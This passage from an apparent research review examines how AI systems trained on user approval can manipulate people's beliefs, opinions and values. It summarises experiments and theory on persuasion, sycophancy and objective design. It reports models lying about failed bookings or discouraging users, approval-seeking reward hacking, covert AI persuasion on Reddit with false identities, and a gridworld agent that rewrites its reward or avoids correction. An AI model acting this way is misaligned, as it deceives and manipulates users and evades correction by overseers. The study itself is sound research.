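The other safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, though no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then relied more on talking people out of booking. The screening model could recognise a plain lie but often missed gentle discouragement. If this holds more widely, such filters would push a system away from deceiving people about what they got and towards changing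 what they want.

The experiment did not confirm the mathematical result about planning further ahead. Williams and colleagues found that training the model over as many as ten steps made it no more harmful than training it over one or two. They blame unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these too are small by the standards of 2026.

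Later work gives some idea of what happens with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Llama model at Meta on the heart reactions people can attach to a chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. They then added its predictions to the usual training for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each.

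| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The model's tone became more bubbly. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so when training put too much weight on hearts, the model began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Its scores for helpfulness and safety also fell. The predictor sometimes scored justified refusals lower because people rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests.

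Training on the approval of real people can therefore produce behaviour that nobody asked for, at the scale of a commercial product. But a cheerful goodbye is far from manipulation, and Han and colleagues counted reactions to messages without measuring whether anyone's values had changed. They found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. This correlation could simply mean that people who like a product keep using it.

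The worse behaviour seen with simulated users may not appear with real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained language models to win over simulated audiences, raises the possibility that real people would discourage this behaviour, because they can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with human ones and found that the simulated users flattered the chatbot more than it flattered them, while the human users flattered it less than it flattered them. Simulations could therefore overstate how easily people reward a flattering model.

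Simulations can also err in the opposite direction, because simulated users may hide a feedback loop that occurs in real conversations. In the human conversations that *PRISM-X* studied, flattery by either side led to more flattery from the other. In its simulated conversations, the model flattered less after the user had flattered more. This difference makes a simulation less realistic as the conversation gets longer.

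It is reasonable to expect that training current models on users' approval will produce behaviour aimed at winning it. Experiments with small models and simulated users have shown models learning to target a susceptible minority, and the method does not depend on the model being small. A chatbot that learns to give people lasting values that are easy to satisfy has been predicted but not demonstrated.

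### A whole population with AI assistants

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, take up a different danger in their model of July 2026. Their assistants try to serve the values a person has shown in the past, and the question is what happens to a society when everyone has one. In each step, a person's values *V* change by

*s*(*N* − *V*) + α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) + a small random amount.

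The second and third terms come from the earlier one-person version and pull the person's values towards the assistant's record, *M*, and the values that suit current circumstances, *E*. The full model adds small random changes and a pull of strength *s* towards *N*, the average values of the person's neighbours in a social network. As before, λ sets how quickly the record updates.

The standard simulation follows 1,000 people for 10,000 steps. Sixty numbers describe each person's values, 40 for matters that concern the whole society and 20 for matters that concern only their community. People do worse the further their values are from *E*. They also use their assistant less when its record of their values differs from what they now value.

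In the model, people have little reason to abandon an assistant that holds them back, because its record still matches them closely. When circumstances change at a steady speed, the gap between a person and the record settles at that speed divided by λ, however strong the assistant's pull is. With the default settings, the gap is 0.02 and people turn to the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 triples their distance from the values that would suit them, from 0.08 to 0.24, but the record matches them as well as before. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it harder to escape because it hides any gap between the person and the record.

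The researchers also simulated sudden upheavals that changed which values suit people. Recovery took longer when the assistants' pull was stronger, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. The equations for one person show the size of the effect at the default learning rates.

| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Steps until the person has closed half the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
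| 0.1 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 80 |

The lock-in in Tomašev and colleagues' model is a long delay that becomes permanent only if circumstances keep changing. They describe a strongly influenced population as trapped after an extreme upheaval, but their run ended 120 steps after the event. By the one-person equations, about 37 per cent of the gap would remain at that point, and it would still be closing. If circumstances then stay the same, the record eventually catches up with the person and stops pulling on them.

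The delay can also spread to institutions. In one extension, *E* moves towards the population's average values, as laws and customs do. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from circumstances, outside pressures would change society at half their own speed without assistants, at a third with the default pull, and at a seventh with α at 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

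Since these assistants don't search for easily satisfied values, the model is less relevant to manufactured values than to the alternative of serving people's past values. If the record never updated, it would act as a snapshot target, and with the default pull, people's values would move only a third as fast as their circumstances.

Updating the record faster reduces the delay. With an instant update, people would lag no further behind than they would without assistants. But an assistant that always serves a person's latest values has a target that changes with those values. This is harmless here because the assistants don't plan. If they searched for the highest score over many years, the faster updates that prevent lock-in would again give them an incentive to make people easier to satisfy.

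Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should weaken its pull and update its record faster when a person's values are far from *E*. In their simulations, this frees people much sooner after an upheaval. If the pull weakens but the record still updates slowly, people adapt, but the assistant then draws them part of the way back.

The proposal requires somebody to know *E*. In the simulation *E* is a set of numbers, but in the real world people disagree about which values suit their circumstances, and an AI that made this judgement would have a great deal of power over them. The values that suit people's circumstances are also not always good. Obedience may suit people best under a dictatorship, but an assistant that slowed their adaptation to it would be helping them. The researchers recognise this problem and say that resisting some social processes may be morally necessary.

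They regard their equations as a first step that takes few resources, to be followed by larger simulations in which language models play the people. But simulated people may not express the values they are assigned. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people the values of real respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. Across some 4,000 conversations and three language models, more than half failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 per cent drifted later. Researchers using such a population to study an AI's influence would have to confirm that its members held the intended values before introducing the AI.

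## How far AI moves people's values in experiments and in use

An AI gains by changing people's values only if it can change them and doing so takes less effort than it saves. Experiments on real people bear on both conditions, but most measure something other than values. A chatbot might change Maria's factual beliefs by convincing her that a wealth tax would raise little money. It might change her opinion on a policy by turning her against the tax. Or it might change her values by making her care less about equality, which would affect her views on many policies.

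A change of opinion can also make someone easier to satisfy, but only on one question and only while it lasts. The sooner it fades, the more work the AI has to do to maintain it.

### Beliefs about facts

Some of the longest-lasting changes are to beliefs about conspiracy theories. In a 2024 experiment led by the psychologist Thomas Costello, short exchanges with ChatGPT lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average. Two months later, the drop had not shrunk significantly (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*).

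Part of that drop may come from how the experiment measured belief. Participants explained their evidence, then rated their belief in an AI-written summary of their view, which often included that evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that a lower rating afterwards could mean they had given up one piece of evidence while still believing in the conspiracy.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The model changed people's beliefs substantially in whichever direction it argued, and participants trusted AI more after talking to the version that promoted the conspiracy. Later corrections undid that version's effect, but this is less reassuring for people who get most of their information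 from the system that misled them, since they may not hear a correction.

### Opinions on policy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral instead.

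| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters had helped choose the proposals and spent about eight hours on paid research. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

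The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

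An AI therefore doesn't need special insight into a person to change their opinion, and it can write the extra text with very little effort. But presenting many facts is most useful on questions that people think facts can settle. It is less clear what facts an AI would use to make someone care less about equality.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. They had also tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the share of the bonus people gave by 21 percentage points, compared with about 7 for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. When the participants got another £1 four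 and a half months later, neither kind of conversation detectably changed how much they gave.

People had agreed to have these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, the researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the political danger.

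This result counts against the idea that an assistant could easily steer people's opinions in passing. It counts less against an AI that is trying to steer them, because the study's AI had to wait for the subject to come up. An AI that gained from changing people's opinions could raise the subject itself, or make discussing it openly interesting enough that people chose to do so.

Reaching people is a large part of the cost of ordinary campaigning, so Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compare chatbots with standard campaign methods on the cost of getting people to receive a message as well as to accept it. Once people do talk to a chatbot, it can persuade them more than an advertisement would. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models were more persuasive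 than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). A political campaign still has to find an audience for its chatbot, but the cost of reaching people hardly applies to a personal assistant, which already has users.

The laboratory results have not shown up clearly in politics or commerce. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success in studies has carried over outside them. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a review for the research group Forethought, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's, partly because its visible effects have been modest.

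Laboratory tests can also understate how persuasive AI can be. Linch describes a covert trial in which researchers from Zurich used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI's accounts were more persuasive than about 98 per cent of human users, whereas in OpenAI's own tests the model's written arguments had ranked ahead of about 78 per cent of human ones. The accounts lied freely about who they were. An ethics board would normally forbid such lies, but an AI maximising a score might still use them.

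Giving someone a new conviction may be harder than weakening an old one. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to make people either more or less sure of their views on topics such as housing and immigration. It reduced their confidence for up to 21 days but never increased it. If values behave the same way, an AI might find it easier to talk people out of wants that are hard to satisfy than to make them passionate about ones that are easy to satisfy. That would be enough to meet a target that counts only unmet wants, but not one that adds up the strength of every satisfied desire.

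### Moral judgements

People readily take moral advice from AI. Landes and colleagues studied everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, such as whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. Participants said they trusted a human philosopher more than an AI, but the same advice changed their answers equally whether the researchers attributed it to the philosopher or the AI. In another experiment, people followed an AI that had just given irrelevant advice on other questions as much as they followed a competent one. The AI's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

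*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that advice can influence people without giving reasons. In the experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, unexplained advice had less influence, while advice with reasons influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans. The results may differ because of the dilemmas used, since people might accept an unexplained recommendation about pizza but want a reason when more is at stake.

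None of this shows that people's morals changed, since someone can follow advice once and forget it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that robot advice shifted people's choices as much as human advice did. But people often moved back towards their original preferences when they heard a different recommendation, and the researchers thought isolated advice was unlikely to change anyone's moral priorities permanently.

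The best evidence of a lasting change comes from a small study in Hong Kong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asked 53 young adults to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then discussed some of the scenarios with each person. Without telling them, it argued for leniency if they had rated the act above the midpoint and for strictness if they had rated it below. For comparison, another chatbot made neutral conversation. These are the average ratings of the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed toward leniency on some acts and strictness on others, and who came back two weeks later.

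| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one of them was trying to influence them.

When people answer the same question twice, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Some of the movement would therefore have happened without the chatbot, and ratings in the neutral scenarios started too near the middle to show how much. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but it would have been simpler to have the chatbot push some people away from the middle.

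The paper's title also claims more than the experiment measured. Participants rated the same scenarios each time, so they may have changed their minds about the manager without caring any less about fairness. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently, which suggests the effect was narrow.

### Basic values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly, using a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranges nineteen basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. One side of the circle contains values concerning a person's own interests, such as achievement and independence, and the other contains values concerning relations with other people, such as tradition and care.

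The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to fill in the questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, three-quarters of the participants could talk it over for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed text that an AI had written. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or promote any values.

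All three chatbots nevertheless moved people's values towards self-interest, and in nearly the same direction on Schwartz's circle. Compared with reading, the shift was between about a third and a half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. It happened mostly because people gave more importance to values such as achievement and power. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference from reading had almost vanished. Sessions typically lasted under half an hour.

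The result suggests that a chatbot can affect which values people apply to a decision without changing the values they hold. That could still raise an AI's score if the score depends on what people choose in the moment, but it would help little if the score depends on people staying easy to satisfy for years.

Such a study can't rule out slow change, however. If each conversation caused a lasting shift of a thousandth of a point on the questionnaire, a study with fifty people per group wouldn't detect it, but the shifts could add up to a full point after a thousand conversations. The covert chatbot's eight weeks of argument are some evidence that shifts in opinion don't accumulate quickly, at least on subjects that come up only occasionally. None of these experiments tested values over a similar period.

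Rahman and colleagues also mention an older result, from before chatbots took on this role. A single 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values had an effect that researchers could still detect four weeks later. People's broader ranking of values usually changes only over years, but it may change sooner if somebody tries to change it, which Rahman's chatbots were not designed to do.

### Social media feeds

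Algorithms that maximise click-through, the chance that a user clicks on what they show, already influence billions of people. Russell argues at the start of *Human Compatible* that such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing users than by learning what they like. He argues that it makes them more predictable, and that it makes them more extreme because people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

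The most relevant field experiment took place on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed spent more time and effort on the platform, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

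Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect, and the X study helps to explain why. Switching the algorithm off on X didn't reverse its influence, because people kept following the accounts it had led them to, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works. Experiments that only switch an algorithm off can therefore miss the effect it had when people first used it. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* also notes this limitation.

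The effect of a single conversation mostly faded within months, but users who follow new accounts keep seeing new posts from them every day. Once the algorithm has changed whom users listen to, those people maintain the change through their posts, and the algorithm doesn't have to do anything more.

The experiment supports Russell's claim that an algorithm built to hold attention can change political opinions. It gives much less support to his explanation, that the algorithm makes people predictable by making them extreme. If that were happening, one would expect left-wing users to move left and right-wing users right, as in the simulated news feed of Kasirzadeh and Evans. The average user on X moved in one direction, and the researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with. They suggest that deeper political identities may take far longer than seven weeks to shift.

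The experiment also cannot separate the algorithm's incentive from its side effects. Conservative posts might have ranked highly because they drew more reactions that day, because of company decisions, or because users who became more conservative were easier to engage later. Only the last would be Russell's mechanism. To test for it, researchers would need to know whether the platform predicted people's clicks more accurately after their opinions had changed, and to compare an algorithm trained on immediate clicks with one trained on engagement over months. That requires access to the platform's models, which outside researchers rarely get.

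### Flattery and attachment in chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively, praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within days.

In an explanation published in early May, OpenAI blamed several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The results of automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

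The model learned to seek approval, as in the training runs with simulated users, but the episode doesn't show that anyone's values changed. People who like praise rated it highly, so the model was exploiting a preference they already had.

OpenAI found out about the problem and responded because users still disliked the model's flattery and complained loudly. If an AI had gradually brought people to value its flattery, they would not have complained, and the trial with real users would have looked as good as it did in April.

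Flattery may still change how people think about themselves and others. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a proposal for research on chatbots with several distinct personas, describes over-agreeable chatbots as making users less willing to repair conflicts with other people and more convinced that they are right. An AI can't provide a friend's forgiveness, so a person who no longer wants to make up with the friend is easier for it to satisfy. But reluctance after one conversation is very different from a settled preference for being alone.

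Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the closest thing to a manufactured value in how people use AI today. *Constructive Alignment* mentions people who come to rely on AI therapists and AI romantic partners as their main source of support. Someone who wants a chatbot's company above all else is easy to satisfy, because the chatbot can supply it at any hour for almost nothing. The addict in Parfit's example, who always has enough of the drug, is in much the same position.

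Still, lonely people may seek out such chatbots, so heavy use alone doesn't show that the chatbot created the desire. A convincing study would randomly assign people to either a more affectionate or a less affectionate chatbot for many months, then take it away and measure what they wanted from their other relationships. Researchers would still have to establish whether the company's training had rewarded attachment or had produced it by accident.

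### Children and other newcomers

If the argument is right, children's values should be the easiest to shape, but the human participants in the persuasion experiments described here were adults. The Hong Kong participants, among the youngest, were 23 on average.

Some research supports this expectation. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to the influence of their peers. It also reports that making a choice changes people's later preferences most often when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain, as many of a child's are. But these findings are about growing up and making choices, so they don't show how much a chatbot tutor or companion adds to the influence of parents, friends and school.

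An experiment that tried to give children lasting, easily satisfied values would be unethical. Researchers could instead compare schools that adopt AI tutors in different years, or follow children whose families make different choices about chatbots. These studies would be slow, because if values formed in childhood last into adult life, the full effect of an AI tutor on today's eight-year-olds won't be visible until the 2040s. They also wouldn't cover the other newcomers in the argument, such as people who have just moved to a new society, and none of the experiments in this section studied those people separately.

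### The cost of changing opinions and values

There is fairly good evidence that an AI can change people's opinions on policy with little effort, provided they will talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up allows a rough estimate of how much conversation would maintain the change. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months, so if it fades at a steady rate, it halves roughly every three and a half months. If each new conversation also works as well as the first, three or four a year, totalling less than an hour, would keep a person's opinion at least 13 points from where it started.

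Both assumptions favor the AI. Effects often fade quickly at first and more slowly later, and people may tire of hearing the same case. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research. A 13-point shift is also an average and would leave many people on the same side as before. Even if the estimate is off several times over, an hour or two is still very little of a chatbot's time.

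The same calculation can't be done for values, because nobody has measured a lasting change in basic values caused by an AI. The only direct measurement among these studies found a shift that faded within minutes, and the chatbots weren't meant to cause one. The Hong Kong study found a change that lasted two weeks, but it was in people's judgments of particular acts. Among X users, party identification didn't change detectably over seven weeks. These results fit the common view that values are much harder to change than opinions, but they don't show how much harder.

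The experiments also test only conversation and the ranking of posts, two of the methods available to an AI that serves a whole society for decades. None lets an AI decide who gets which job or what children learn, or withdraw an option and wait for people to stop wanting it. None uses a highly capable system that is rewarded for how satisfied people are many years later and can keep using whatever methods increase that reward.

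If an AI plans far enough ahead, the long-term gain from changing people's values can outweigh even a very large one-time loss. That gain depends largely on whether people return to their old values once the AI stops influencing them. Opinion changes fade after a single conversation, which suggests that people might. But the accounts that X's users kept following suggest that an AI could prevent this return by changing whom people listen to.

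## Restrictions built into the AI's objective

Nobody knows how hard it would be for a capable AI to change people's values, so designers can't assume it would be too hard. They could instead rewrite the objective so that the AI gains nothing from changing those values. Let *R*(*s*, *a*; θ) be the score that a person with values θ gives to action *a* in situation *s*. A rolling target adds up *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θₜ) over every step *t*, where θₜ is the person's values at that step. Because the AI can change θₜ, most of the proposed repairs replace it with something the AI can't change.

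### Judging everything by initial values

The simplest replacement is θ₀, the values people hold when the AI starts work. The AI then maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ₀). If it makes people want something easier to provide, it earns only as much for providing it as it would have under their original values, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

The drawback is that this target locks in the values a person starts with. In Carroll and colleagues' example, it protects Bob only because he initially dislikes conspiracy content. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first met him, its best plan would be to keep showing him the content and to draw him back if he lost interest. Asking him again from time to time what he wants might not help, because if the AI has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one.

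An AI can lock in people's values without persuading anyone. The same paper adapts a cooking game in which a player and a robot share a kitchen, and the player comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A number between 0 and 1 measures how much of that enjoyment comes from carrying onions rather than delivering finished dishes. A player who starts at 0 cares only about dishes, but carrying a single onion raises the number to 0.5. A robot that serves the player's initial values therefore has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when one more onion would help the team.

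Less obviously, a snapshot target can reward an AI for changing people. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek wants above all to write poetry, even if it doesn't make him happy, but left alone he never starts. If an AI pushes him into a poet's life, he comes to hate it and rates each further step at −10. Suppose that before becoming a poet he rates each step of that life at +10 (an invented figure). Over ten steps, an AI serving those earlier values scores 100 by making him a poet and keeping him one. By the values he holds at the time, every step after the first is a loss, and the losses continue for as long as the AI keeps encouraging him.

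Derek never made his ambition conditional on enjoying it, so one could fairly say of the first year that he got what he asked for. That defence gets weaker as the years go on and nobody is left who still wants the poems. If the AI's objective is instead to satisfy the values Derek has at the end, the best plan is stranger. The AI keeps him a poet until the last step and then stops, so that he recovers his old ambition in time to approve of the whole career.

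In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but would like to drink two, and he rates this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. This outcome gets a perfect score of 0 by his original values but −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

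### The case for fixing present values anyway

Some people would accept lock-in, provided that the values being fixed are general enough. On this view, people have values about particular matters, such as diet or marriage, and higher-order values about how those should change. They may be happy for the particular values to drift, but only under the permanent control of the higher-order ones. The alternative is to want future people to be satisfied whatever they turn out to want, which leads naturally to a population that is content to do nothing all day. Most people alive now care whether their descendants get what they want, so fixing present values would still leave room for the descendants' wishes, but on terms set today.

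Russell's objection to fixing today's values in an AI's objective is that few people now would want to live by the values of second-century Rome. Nobody alive today seems wise enough to choose values for all later generations. Defenders answer that we are glad to have left our ancestors' values behind because we judge by our own, and that our ancestors would have been sorry to see theirs abandoned. Those ancestors might also have accepted our views on reflection, just as people today might turn against the meat industry if they thought it through.

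A thought experiment challenges the critics' view. Suppose human values naturally alternated between a thousand years of freedom and kindness and a thousand years of slavery and cruelty. An AI that follows whatever people value would serve each age in turn. Values other than one's own are easier to defend in the abstract than when they are specified.

Over a century, nearly everyone dies and other people take their place, so a society's values can change completely without many individuals changing their minds. Fixing present values therefore looks more like imposing commitments on other people than holding people to their own.

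The proposal gives a clear reason to reject manufactured values, but it needs an agreed list of higher-order values, and people disagree about those too.

### When the AI misreads the values it holds fixed

An AI usually has to infer people's values from their behaviour, and a wrong theory of behaviour can lead it to manipulate those values despite restrictions meant to prevent this. In the forum post *Heroin model*, Stuart Armstrong describes an AI that can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone, and then observes how strongly the person seeks or avoids the drug. The AI treats the person's preferences as a historical fact that it can learn but not alter, and it assumes that people act rationally on them. Those preferences may be conditional, so someone could love heroin if forced to take it and prefer to avoid it otherwise.

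At first the AI knows little except that people tend to think heroin is bad, so it leaves the person alone. Then it learns that people search desperately for more heroin after a forced dose but mildly avoid it without one. If people are rational, the only preferences that fit both facts are a strong liking for heroin after a forced dose and a mild dislike without one. Satisfying a strong preference counts for more than satisfying a mild one, so the AI forces the drug on the person.

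Learning to predict people better made the AI dangerous. According to its model, the values it served never changed. More observation wouldn't correct this error, because any behaviour is consistent with rationality if the preferences are complicated enough.

A commenter objected that behaviour can't show which branch is better. If 1,000 were subtracted from the value of everything that follows a forced dose, the person would still act the same way, so whether the AI forces the drug would depend on its arbitrary starting beliefs. The commenter also asked why craving should be evidence that having heroin is wonderful, when it might equally show that going without is terrible, and Armstrong accepted the point. The commenter suggested looking at whether people try to bring about or prevent the injection.

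The objection seems right about this version of the model, but it leaves the AI's choice undetermined, so it offers little protection. The remedy must also assume that people's efforts before the injection reveal what they really want, which the AI can't confirm by watching them.

### Planning by today's values and reading them again tomorrow

An AI could instead take a new snapshot of a person's values at every step, as Robbie might do with Harriet's every morning. At step *k* it maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θₖ) over all later steps. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

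Like Robbie, such an AI has no reason to make people easier to please. Whether it resists changes in their values depends on how it plans. If it foresees that it will serve different values tomorrow, it can also foresee that it will then undo today's work, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It has no such reason if it plans as though it will always serve today's values.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The mistake is corrected if the agent walks past the user. Other tiles let the agent alter its reward function itself.

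| Agent | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Alters its reward function to pay for both, then collects both |
| Plans by current reward and foresees the correction | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Plans by current reward and ignores the correction | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

Ignoring the update has some drawbacks. The agent may carry rocks into the goal area and later have to carry them out again. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, as an agent that foresees changes would.

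The good result in the last row also assumes that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. That can hold for a setting in a computer's memory, but it fails for people's values, because people act on them. If Harriet stops caring about her garden, she stops watering it. An AI that plans today for a flourishing garden therefore has a reason to keep her interested, even if it never considers what she will ask for tomorrow.

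Carroll and colleagues work out the best behaviour for an AI that replans at every step. In Derek's case, the AI pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious and leaves him alone once he is an unhappy poet. He would then return to his old life and ambition, and the AI would push him again. Because the AI keeps taking new readings of people's values, it also acts on any changes since the last reading, including changes that it caused by accident or that an advertiser caused on purpose.

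### Judging by the values people would have had without the AI

The no-AI baseline allows for values that change over time but does not reward the AI for steering them. The AI maximises the sum over *t* and θ of P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ), where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing.

Suppose Alice told her assistant to refuse any request for fast food. Using invented figures, say an order scores −10 if she would still hold to that rule without the assistant's influence, and +10 if she would have dropped it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that she would have dropped it by now, an order scores 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4, and the assistant refuses. If the chance is 60 per cent, an order scores +2, and the assistant places it. The assistant uses what Alice says on the day only as evidence of what she would have wanted without its influence.

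This baseline removes the reward for manufacturing values and most of the lock-in, but it doesn't help Derek. Without the AI he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the AI judges every step by the values of that dreamer and still pushes him. The baseline also excludes improvements in values that come from the AI's help. If an AI tutor teaches a child to love mathematics, the AI still judges outcomes by the values the child would have had without learning to love it.

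Designers could use the same baseline as a constraint. The AI then maximises the rolling score, but may choose only among plans that leave every path of values exactly as likely as if it had done nothing. Under this rule it has to leave Derek alone, along with nearly everyone else. Even a tutor that made one pupil in a thousand slightly fonder of algebra would break the rule. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples the only permitted policy is inaction. The penalty that researchers tried on simulated recommenders is similar to these rules but less strict, because it discourages departures from the baseline without forbidding them.

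### Scoring only some of an action's effects

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes an objective that lets the AI affect people's values but doesn't reward it for doing so. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Let *Z* be the delicate part and *Z*₀ the state it would be in if the AI took some default action. The AI scores each plan in a simulation where *Z* is set to *Z*₀, so a plan can earn reward through its other effects but not through its effect on *Z*.

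Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route would give 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short route. When the researchers gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short route, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

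Designers can set *Z*₀ for human values in three ways. They can simulate how values would develop under a default policy they trust, apply a rule of thumb for how values usually drift, or keep values fixed at their current measurement. The last is the easiest and suits cases where designers expect values to change little.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as delicate but allowing the recommender to influence their loyalty. Interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Krueger and colleagues had tried moving recommenders between copies of the simulation, which slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

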